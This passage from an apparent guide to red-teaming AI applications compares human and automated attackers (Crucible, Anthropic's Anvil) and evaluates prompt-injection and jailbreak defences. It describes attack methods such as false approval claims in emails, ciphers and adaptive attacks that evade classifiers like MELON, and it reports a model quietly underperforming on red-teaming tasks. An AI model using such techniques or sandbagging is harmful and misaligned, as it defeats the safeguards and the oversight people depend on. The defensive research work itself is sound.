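- **Model testing** puts a fixed list of questions to the application, to confirm that it does what its developer claims.
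- **Red teaming** has people try to make it break its rules.
- **Field testing** has people use it for an ordinary task and then fill in a questionnaire. NIST wants this to reveal whether, how often and for whom the application does good or harm.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. One application had to discuss television series without giving spoilers, which represented any information a system should withhold. Another planned meals around a user's dietary needs, and a third gave travel advice, where the risk was that it would state falsehoods confidently. An application could also fail by withholding something it was allowed to share.

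Annotators labelled 508 conversations, and NIST (2025) combined their labels with users' questionnaire answers into a score from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. It published three examples:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, since each had a different task. Within each row, though, the results can be compared, and the kind of test that produced the worst result varies by application. The travel adviser did well on the fixed questions and worse against attackers. The meal planner did worst on the fixed questions, perhaps because most of them specified a difficulty, such as a nut allergy or coeliac disease, that many ordinary users don't have.

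The television application did worst with ordinary users, apparently because it avoided spoilers by telling them too little. In the questionnaire, they reported no spoilers but gave it middling marks for helpfulness and completeness. A red team that counted only spoilers would have missed this problem.

Field testing can also miss problems, because users may not recognize an error such as a wrong route in a travel plan. Users of the travel and meal applications gave them better (lower) scores than the annotators did (1.67 against 3.06 for travel, and 2.03 against 3.56 for meals).

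The scores are early and experimental, and NIST is still working out how to express their uncertainty. In September 2026, it published a manual for planning such evaluations.

### When raters disagree

Even with simple rules, ARIA's annotators were often unsure. In 111 of 741 judgments, they couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rule. Insults and stereotypes are harder to judge. STAR's raters reached an agreement of 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance, or 0.47 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Agreement was about the same in Anthropic's 2022 exercise, which, unlike STAR, did not match raters to groups.

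Some of this disagreement is noise. Annotators in Singapore ran short of time, and people everywhere misread things. Suppose each rater makes an accidental mistake on one conversation in ten. If three raters vote, the majority will be wrong only when at least two of them make a mistake:

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

The vote reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and a panel of five would reduce it to 0.9%.

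Suppose the shop's assistant makes a remark that everyone from one region and nobody else recognises as an insult. If a tenth of the raters come from that region, then by the same calculation a majority will flag the insult 2.8% of the time on a panel of three and 0.9% of the time on a panel of five. Adding raters helped with the first problem but makes this one worse, because a majority vote overrules the few raters who recognise the insult just as it overrules the few who make a mistake.

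One way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to check whether the disagreement follows the raters' backgrounds. In STAR it did for hate speech, by nine percentage points, but not clearly for stereotypes. Another is to read the raters' reasons, which often reveal a third kind of disagreement, about the rule itself. STAR's raters disagreed about whether a story containing a stereotype promotes it, and whether the model is to blame if a user tricked it. In Singapore, a model suggested that a man from Bihar look for a partner in cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this as exclusion, but IMDA notes that many people in India look for a partner from their own region. Adding raters can't resolve such cases, so the organisers have to decide what the rule means and put it in the instructions.

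Arbitration improves on voting because one well-argued explanation can outweigh a careless rating. The problem of who decides remains, since the arbitrator is also one person, and two members of the same group can disagree as much as two strangers. The shop could settle questions of fact, such as whether a reply disclosed an address, by majority vote. For possible insults, it would do better to follow up any objection from a member of the group concerned and to report the groups' ratings separately.

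### Who takes part

Critics often object that participants in public exercises are neither representative nor trained. Visitors to a hacker conference are not a cross-section of the public, and nine small teams of experts can't represent most of Asia. Even STAR, which recruited for diversity, fell short of its recruitment targets for non-binary people and for Asian and Hispanic men.

The organisers reply that relying on companies' own teams is worse. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that these teams are often less diverse and tend to use the company's categories of harm instead of those its users would choose. Humane Intelligence accepted any US resident aged 18 or over for ARIA's red teaming, and 457 people enrolled. The DEF CON organisers brought in 220 students from 18 states.

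The organisers say they recruited people for what they already knew. IMDA didn't expect experts on culture to know how to test a language model, so it taught them to use the platform and gave them sample prompts and time to practise. Humane Intelligence used the ARIA exercise as a qualifying round. It chose the team for its next event, at a cybersecurity conference, from the 30 highest scorers.

The Singapore figures give this argument some support. Annotators accepted 60.8% of the replies that online participants flagged, almost the same as the 60.4% for the invited experts. The experts averaged about 25 accepted replies each in half a day, while the online participants averaged six over twelve days. The two contests differed in other ways, but there is no sign that opening the exercise to more people raised the share of false alarms.

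The reply is strong if the aim is to discover harms, because one person from Vietnam can point out a bias that nobody else on the team had heard of. It is weak if the aim is to estimate how common a harm is, which requires a representative sample and a record of failed attempts. Selecting the highest scorers makes a team better at attacking but less representative of the public. Humane Intelligence helped run most of these exercises, and its staff wrote much of the case for them.

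Based on 26 interviews and visits to three public events, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) raise the concern in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that the public gets to test systems companies have already built but has no say in what they build. Better recruitment wouldn't change that. The shop could consult some of its customers before it writes the assistant's instructions, while they can still object to a machine deciding their refunds.

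## Human and automated red teams compared

When a program can check whether an attack worked, for example whether a chatbot has given away a password, researchers can give people and software the same task and count how often each succeeds.

### Typing against scripting

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) used records from Crucible, a public website of hacking puzzles run by their security company, Dreadnode. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users sent 214,271 messages to 30 puzzles built on language models. In some puzzles a chatbot had to keep a string of characters secret, and in another it had to protect a hidden database table. Users could type messages into a chat window or write a program to send them over an API.

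Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who typed every attempt by hand. Automation was rare, occurring in 347 of about 6,600 user-puzzle pairs.

The researchers had to infer who was using a program from the speed, number and content of the messages. They applied fixed rules first, then a trained classifier and two language models. One rule labelled any session of ten or fewer messages as manual. Somebody who sent three messages and lost interest therefore lowered the manual success rate, and few people would write a program and then give up so soon. Users who could write a program may also have been better attackers to begin with.

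The number of attempts matters even more. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 messages and manual ones 8.0. Across the whole site, 1.97% of messages succeeded. If each message independently had that chance of success, 8 messages would solve a puzzle about 15% of the time and 472 would almost always solve it. The programs could therefore have won just by sending more messages, even if those messages were no better than a person's. Persistence is still useful, as one program got into the hidden table on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped. But on another puzzle, a person extracted the secret in 12 messages by presenting the request as a game.

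People who solved a puzzle by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, and automated solutions took 11.6 minutes. These times are a poor measure of which method is faster, because people are unlikely to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in a minute. Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation suits systematic searches and people suit creative problems, but their timings don't consistently support this. On the systematic puzzles, people were faster by a median of 13 minutes. Some puzzles also had only one or two automated solutions.

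### How Anvil works

Most of the automation on Crucible predates agents that can plan a long attack by themselves. Anthropic has since compared such agents with people directly. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to build, by January 2027, an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. It declared the goal met on 6 October 2026.

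The system is called Anvil. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese trade press account of Anthropic's technical post, describes how it works:

1. Researchers choose a goal, such as a question that the target's safeguards should stop it from answering. They can also supply starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns or writing it in a foreign language.
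2. Anvil starts many separate sessions in parallel. In each one, a Claude model attacks the same target and its safeguard classifiers.
3. Claude sends a message, reads the reply and revises its next message, until it succeeds or runs out of budget.

The third step is the loop from PAIR, except that Claude decides what to try over a long conversation. Anvil also has tools that Anthropic's previous automated system lacked, for exploring complicated strategies and for probing the classifier's scores. With similar budgets, the old system completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks and Anvil completed 118.

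### Eight questions about biology

Anthropic first compared Anvil with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. It gave Anvil the same eight questions and tested it on three generations of classifier, making 24 pairings of question and classifier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* explains that the baseline for each pairing was the best human submission. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak in 23 pairings and an equally severe one in the other.

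Anvil needed 24 to 48 hours. In one of the bounties, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one question, weaker ones for three and nothing for the other four. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average after the same number of requests, so its advantage, unlike that of the programs on Crucible, didn't come only from making more attempts.

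Anthropic also compared universal jailbreaks, which are templates that work on many questions with small changes. These worry developers more because one template can get a model to answer questions across a whole subject. The company compared the two best human-made candidates from its latest bounty with three from Anvil, and Anvil's had higher average and maximum severity.

The goal Anthropic wrote in February covered both chemical and biological weapons, but this comparison covers only biology. It is strong evidence about those eight questions, but the part of the claim about chemical weapons needs a separate test.

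### Fifty-four strategies

People still tried more kinds of attack. Anthropic took a sample of attack records from each side, had Claude describe the methods and grouped them into 54 clusters. 智东西 gives the breakdown:

| Who used the strategy | Clusters | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil had the higher average score in 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median score 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median score 0.65 |

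People used 48 of the 54 strategies and Anvil used 36. When both used a strategy, Anvil usually carried it out better.

The low median for the 18 strategies that only people used measures only how well people carried them out. Anvil did better on most of the shared strategies, so it may well get more out of these too, and the obvious next experiment is to supply them as starting strategies. Some of the 30 shared strategies may have reached Anvil as starting strategies, in which case people deserve part of the credit for them. The counts also depend on how finely Claude divided the clusters, and a strategy missing from a sample may still be in the full records.

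### What counts as breaking a cybersecurity safeguard

The target only had to give dangerous information in the biology tests, but in the cybersecurity tests it had to carry out a complete attack in a simulated environment without setting off the classifiers. These attacks used old flaws in real software, such as Chrome's JavaScript engine.

Outside experts received six tasks and four versions of the models, or 24 pairings. They tried 22 and reported success in 11. Anthropic read the records and found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used a second model, with weak safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic counts a success only if the protected target completes every step itself, so only two of the 11 counted. Anvil succeeded in all 24 pairings under this definition, and its first success in each took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

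The strict definition is the right one for testing a safeguard, because without it an attacker could do the hard part elsewhere and credit the target with the result. Such a rule is especially important for Anvil, whose attacker is a capable model that could do much of the work itself. But a criminal wouldn't care which model wrote the code. Assessing whether protected models make real attacks easier therefore requires looking at all 11 of the experts' successes and how much the protected model contributed to each. If the experts didn't know about the rule when they started, they also had no reason to avoid doing the hard part elsewhere.

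Anthropic also ran Anvil with the target's safeguards off, and most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 with the safeguards on. The largest increase was 28-fold. But the safeguards rarely stopped the attacks altogether. On the hardest set of tasks, Anvil still broke through the safeguards of Claude Opus 5 after an average of about 2,800 messages per task.

### Leaks of hidden reasoning

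In a third comparison, attackers tried to get a protected model to reveal the private reasoning it writes before answering, which Anthropic wants to keep hidden. The model was working on problems in mathematics, science and programming. A leak counted as serious if its completeness passed a set threshold.

Human experts needed about 102,200 requests and more than 27 hours to find their first serious leak, while Anvil needed 435 requests. After about 102,200 requests, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 target tasks. The worst leaks on each side were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage here was speed and breadth.

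The headline ratio, 102,200 to 435, is about 235 to 1. It is very imprecise because it depends on one success for each side. If each side's messages had a constant, independent chance of success, a 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 6 to about 9,000. Anvil was almost certainly more efficient, but the figure of 235 is too uncertain to use for planning, and the 38 tasks are better evidence.

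The experts sent 102,200 requests in 27 hours, or about one a second, which a small team could hardly do by typing. They almost certainly used programs of their own, so the comparison was between specialists with scripts and an agent that needed no specialist to steer it.

### Testing successive safeguards

Anthropic then used Anvil to measure whether its protection against these leaks was improving. To save time, it built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had already worked. Evaluations with the library took three hours instead of about a day and still ranked the versions of the safeguards in the same order.

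The company ran both static and adaptive tests, and scored the adaptive ones by how many requests Anvil needed before half its sessions produced a serious leak. It also tracked how often attempts to extract reasoning succeeded in real API traffic.

| Measure | Earlier safeguards | Later safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Static: fixed attacks that got through | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive: requests needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
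| Adaptive: requests needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Live traffic: successful extraction, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Live traffic: successful extraction, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All three improved, but by different amounts. The share of fixed attacks that succeeded fell by a factor of almost 80, while an attacker who could adapt needed only three to three and a half times as many requests. A company that tested only with fixed attacks would think it had nearly solved the problem.

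Anthropic says it made other improvements to its defences over the same period, so it can't credit Anvil with the whole fall in successful attacks by real users. It claims only that the fall accompanied better results against Anvil. This correlation is useful because it suggests that Anvil's attacks resemble real ones closely enough to guide repairs. But the success rate in live traffic would also fall if the most skilled attackers gave up or moved to another model, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

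### Is the contest fair?

A fair comparison would give human and automated red teams the same goal, time, budget, access and feedback, and have the same judge apply the same rule to both. No published comparison meets all these conditions.

**Time** is the hardest to compare. The bounty's 430 hours are the total hours people worked, while Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are clock time, during which many sessions ran at once. Fifty parallel sessions over 48 hours would total 2,400 hours of attacking, so the two figures are not comparable as measures of effort. Anvil is still faster in clock time, which matters most to a developer with a few days left before a release.

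Counting requests to the target is better, though it leaves out both the computing power Claude uses to think between messages and the thinking a person does. Measuring the cost in money would include both. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. FAR.AI was comparing targets, but money would also work for comparing attackers, with wages and prizes counted for humans and computing costs for automated systems.

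Access and feedback probably favoured Anvil. An outsider usually learns only whether the classifier blocked a message, whereas Anvil can probe the classifier's scores. Anthropic once gave classifier scores to testers from the US and UK governments, and concluded in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that such data speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities. If the bounty participants had no scores, some of Anvil's lead comes from better information. The comparison between GPT-Red and human contestants had a similar problem, since Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red test its drafts on the target ("Training models to attack by reinforcement learning").

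Automated attacks can also outperform human attackers without this advantage. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed a fully automated attack whose only feedback is whether each input was blocked. It succeeded against Anthropic classifiers on which more than 3,700 hours of human attacks had produced only one full success ("Turning findings into fixes and release decisions").

The two sides may also have had different goals. In an earlier bounty, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic asked researchers for universal jailbreaks. Someone hoping to be paid for a template that works everywhere has little reason to spend much time making one answer slightly more dangerous. If the 2026 bounties had similar rules, those rules would explain part of Anvil's lead on single questions, though not its lead on universal jailbreaks.

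The last condition is a shared rule for what counts as success. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the field has no standard definition of it. Anthropic deserves credit for writing down its criterion eight months before it declared the goal met, but the criterion was only that Anvil's findings be "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers, used more precise measures for 1,700 hours of human testing: the rate at which testers found vulnerabilities and the shortest time anyone took to find one. A future comparison could apply both measures to people and agents.

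These problems make the exact ratios unreliable, but they are less likely to reverse the result, because Anvil won by wide margins in three fields.

### An attacker that can't or won't attack

Anvil's success depends heavily on its attacker model. Anthropic found that a stronger Claude model usually breaks through a larger share of a target's safeguards. A result such as "9,003 requests" therefore goes out of date quickly, because next year's attacker model may need far fewer requests to break the same safeguards. The shop should record the attacker model with every result and repeat old tests when a stronger model comes out.

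Outside testers may not be able to use the strongest attackers. In one test, Anthropic left the attacker model's safeguards on, and they blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of those at the first request. A classifier cannot detect whether the person asking for help with a jailbreak works on a safety team. A university group that pays for Claude like any other customer would probably be blocked if it aimed a copy of Anvil at biology. It would need special permission from the developer, or a weaker open model that produces weaker attacks. The shop is in a better position because an email asking for an undeserved refund looks much less alarming than a question about a pathogen.

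Counting blocked sessions as failed attacks also distorts the results, because the target gets credit for the attacker's safeguards. Testers should report these sessions separately.

An automated attacker might also hold back effort. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that OpenAI's model underperformed on safety research tasks, including red teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. A red team that relied on such a model could wrongly conclude that its target is robust. One safeguard is to plant a known weakness in a copy of the application and check that the attacker finds it. The attacker might still try harder on some goals than on others, so this check should use goals similar to the real ones.

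### Who should do what

Agents now do better than people when the goal is set in advance and the results can be scored. They find more severe jailbreaks sooner, carry out known strategies more skilfully and can repeat the exercise after every change. People contribute a wider range of strategies. They also decide what to test for, but these comparisons provide no evidence on whether they do that better than agents would, because both sides received the same goals. No published study has yet given people and agents only an application and compared how well they find kinds of failure that its developer hadn't listed. The imitated voice that testers noticed in GPT-4o suggests that people would do well at this, but it is a single example, with no agent for comparison.

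Companies still pay people to attack language models. In October 2026, the month Anthropic declared its goal met, Gray Swan relaunched its public contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic likewise describes bounties and expert testing as complements.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with promising attacks and programs then explore the variations. The strategy clusters are better evidence on this than the solve rates. People had 18 ideas that Anvil's records lacked, and Anvil was usually better at putting a shared idea into practice. The solve rates seem to favor programs alone, since users who mixed the two methods on a puzzle solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who used only programs. But many users probably mixed methods because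 the first one had failed, so the mixed group would have had the harder puzzles.

This suggests that the shop should start with human testers. Two or three people, including someone from the returns desk, could spend a day trying to cheat the test copy of the assistant and writing down every idea, even those that fail. An agent could then use each idea as a starting strategy and try a few hundred variations overnight, with success measured from the payment log. In the morning, somebody should read the successful attacks and a sample of the failures, because the agent may have found a loophole in the scoring, and a failed attack may have made the assistant do something that nobody thought to score. Anything new they find becomes a goal for the next night.

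## Turning findings into fixes and release decisions

Suppose the agent that attacks the shop's test assistant overnight finds an email that gets a refund on an order too old to return. The email falsely states that a manager has already approved the refund. Before changing anything, the red team should check that it can reproduce the result. It restores the same version of the assistant and the same data, sends the email 50 times and gets 18 refunds. It then removes the sentence about the manager, sends the email another 50 times and gets none. The refunds clearly depend on the false claim of approval, and the team now has a short test case that anyone can rerun.

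### Rating severity

How urgently the shop should act depends on how serious the finding is. Security teams rate ordinary software flaws on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Jailbreaks had no such scale in June 2026, when a disagreement about one jailbreak led to a leading model being taken offline.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until 1 July. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the government had never used export controls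 on an AI model in this way.

Anthropic meanwhile tried to reproduce the finding on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the jailbreak had given attackers nothing new.

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has four axes, which the shop could adapt to its refund email:

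| Axis | What it measures | What the shop could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Does the email get more money than ordinary returns fraud? |
| Breadth | How many different tasks it works on | Does it also work on other orders, or for customers' addresses? |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with language models an attack takes | Could anyone copy the email and send it? |
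| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Would a fraudster think of it unaided? |

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor may raise the calculated level, for example if no repair is likely soon or the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another, but may not lower it.

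Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

By this standard, Amazon's finding looks minor. Measuring what an attacker gains is sensible, but Anthropic drafted the scale just after an incident in which it had a large stake. Its partners did, however, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The moving baseline is also a problem, because if developers measure jailbreaks of their own models against what other models will do, one capable and badly protected model lowers everybody's ratings.

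CNAS proposes that government agencies reproduce and rate jailbreaks. Its four axes include depth, which is whether a jailbreak keeps working for only one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, proposed a scale modelled on CVSS.

None of these scales suits a social harm. If the assistant refuses refunds to one group more often than to others, there is no attacker whose skill or tools the shop could assess. The shop would do better to estimate how many customers are affected, how much each loses and whether they could tell they were being treated differently.

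### Choosing a repair

The refund email exploits two weaknesses. The model believed a claim that appeared only in the text of an email, and the payment software then acted on the model's request without checking it. The shop could address either:

| Repair | What it would mean here | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns to distrust approvals that arrive by email | Only the model's developer can do it, and other wordings may still work |
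| Classifier | A filter blocks emails that look like injections | It also blocks some honest emails |
| Permissions | The assistant has no refund tool while it reads mail | Staff have to start each refund separately |
| Product design | The payment software looks for the approval in the shop's own records | It protects only against this kind of loss |

The last repair is the best one for this finding ("Testing the whole application for security vulnerabilities"). A classifier is quicker to install, but honest emails far outnumber fraudulent ones, so even a low error rate can block many customers. If the shop receives 1,000 honest emails and two fraudulent ones a day, a classifier that catches 95% of the fraud and wrongly blocks 2% of honest emails will stop about two attacks a day and block about 20 honest emails.

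Anthropic chose a classifier for Fable 5 because a general-purpose model has no specific policy, such as a returns policy, to check against. Together with the government, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging, which is a large drawback given that Anthropic considered the finding minor.

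A test of the repair must therefore include legitimate requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index helps in choosing a model to rent. To test its own repair, the shop should also check that the assistant still pays refunds that a manager has approved.

### Why a repair can pass the old test

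The 99% for Fable 5 measures how well the new classifier stops the technique that Amazon reported, not how well it would stop somebody who knows about the fix and changes the technique. Google DeepMind found how large the difference between the two can be when it trained Gemini to resist indirect prompt injection (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*).

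In tests of Gemini, a user asked the model to summarise an email or calendar event that an attacker had written. The attacker wanted Gemini to send out private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. A highly successful attack against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences cost less than $10 to develop.

For Gemini 2.5, they turned such attacks into training data in three steps:

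1. Generate a wide range of conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to private information.
2. Run automated attacks, including TAP, and use the successful ones as examples from which a model writes thousands more.
3. Run the model with an added warning about private data, keep the replies that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked, and train the model on them.

They then tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed on Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5, but when they adapted the attacks to Gemini 2.5, many worked again. The table shows the share of test conversations in which the best attack obtained a passport number. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

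| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, measured in percentage points across the six comparisons. Much of that drop comes from Beam Search, which adds strings of random tokens. An attacker can choose the method, so the worst result matters more than the average. TAP's readable attacks still succeeded nearly every time through the calendar.

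The training still made most attacks harder without noticeably reducing the model's general abilities, and it worked better when combined with a warning not to reveal private information. Adding the warning cut TAP's success through the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%, while the same warning on Gemini 2.0 had left it at 10.8%. However, a blanket warning would also get in the way of a user who wants to send a passport number to an airline, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it would work less well against more complicated attacks.

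A retest should still include old attacks. Shi and colleagues tried three attack methods on eight defences for Gemini 2.0, and in eight of the 24 combinations, attacks developed without the defence worked better than those adapted to it. A defence can give confusing feedback to the search for new attacks without making the model safe. The shop should therefore rerun last month's emails and also have its attacker develop new attacks from scratch against the repaired assistant, using a description of the repair.

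### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences in this way. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack to suit each defence. The automated attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning or evolutionary search.

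They tested several of the defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces described earlier. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of AgentDojo's fixed attack | Success of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 75% | 28% | 99% |
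| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial classifier | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 58% | 0% | 89% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. A team that tested only the fixed attack would have thought PIGuard and MELON were perfect.

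MELON failed against an attack adapted to its detection method. It runs the agent twice, the second time with a request to summarise the outside text in place of the user's real request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the text as containing an injection. With this information, the attacker model wrote injections that took effect only when the task was not a summary, and its success rate on Llama 3.3 70B rose from 76% to 95%.

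The other five defences did no better. Three of them, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, trained the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and in 98% of tests against RPO, which adds an automatically optimised prompt to block jailbreaks. The last defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the incoming text. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but an attack that redefined the user's task got past it every time.

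The fixed attack was especially misleading on GPT-5 Mini, where it never worked with any of the defences or with none. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defences added no robustness, which fits most of their results but not this one. Their search varied a lot from run to run, so a second run might narrow the gap.

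They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. People collectively broke all 29 scenarios that both sides attacked, while the automated search broke 69% within 800 queries. But the search ran only once per scenario, and up to several hundred people tried each one. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Stronger automated attackers have since overtaken human contestants on some tasks ("Human and automated red teams compared").

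A defence that eventually fails can still slow an attacker down. In one contest scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. At those rates, a fraudster would need about nine emails on average without a defence and 250 with MELON, which gives the shop more chance to notice. But these rates are noisy, and in another scenario attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it.

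The pattern is older than language models. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences for earlier machine learning models, even though the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. An adaptive test is therefore adequate only if somebody, preferably not the defence's developer, has put real effort into breaking that particular defence.

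Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text, because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of their scenarios. "Testing the whole application for security vulnerabilities" describes the limits of these defences.

### Anthropic's classifiers, version by version

Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers to let a model discuss chemistry but not chemical weapons, a problem that removing a tool can't solve. The classifiers screen the model's inputs and outputs. A written list of principles, called the constitution, sets out what is allowed, such as a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many sample prompts and replies. Software then translates some of them or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the classifiers train on the results.

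Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty programme in which 183 active participants attacked a prototype over two months, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. The programme offered up to $15,000 for a single universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype was not a practical product, because it refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run.

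Anthropic then built a version that used less compute and refused fewer requests. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, the success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase could still be real, in which case a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more of them.

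In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make this version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. In the last two days, four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid them $55,000 in total. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing alarming words with harmless ones.

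The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix the weaknesses it found.

Government testers in the US and UK looked for weaknesses in later versions, before and after release. Anthropic gave them models with protections ranging from none to all, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to one safeguard after another. They found that a false claim that a human had reviewed the material could get it past the classifiers, much like the false approval in the shop's refund email. Anthropic patched that flaw. Another universal jailbreak disguised harmful conversations from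 the classifiers, and the company redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks instead of blocking only that disguise.

By January 2026, testers had made 198,000 attempts to break a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS, although they still found narrower ones. The UK AI Security Institute later broke Anthropic's classifiers with a fully automated attack. Anthropic has since used its own automated attacker, Anvil, to test newer classifiers.

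### Deciding whether to release

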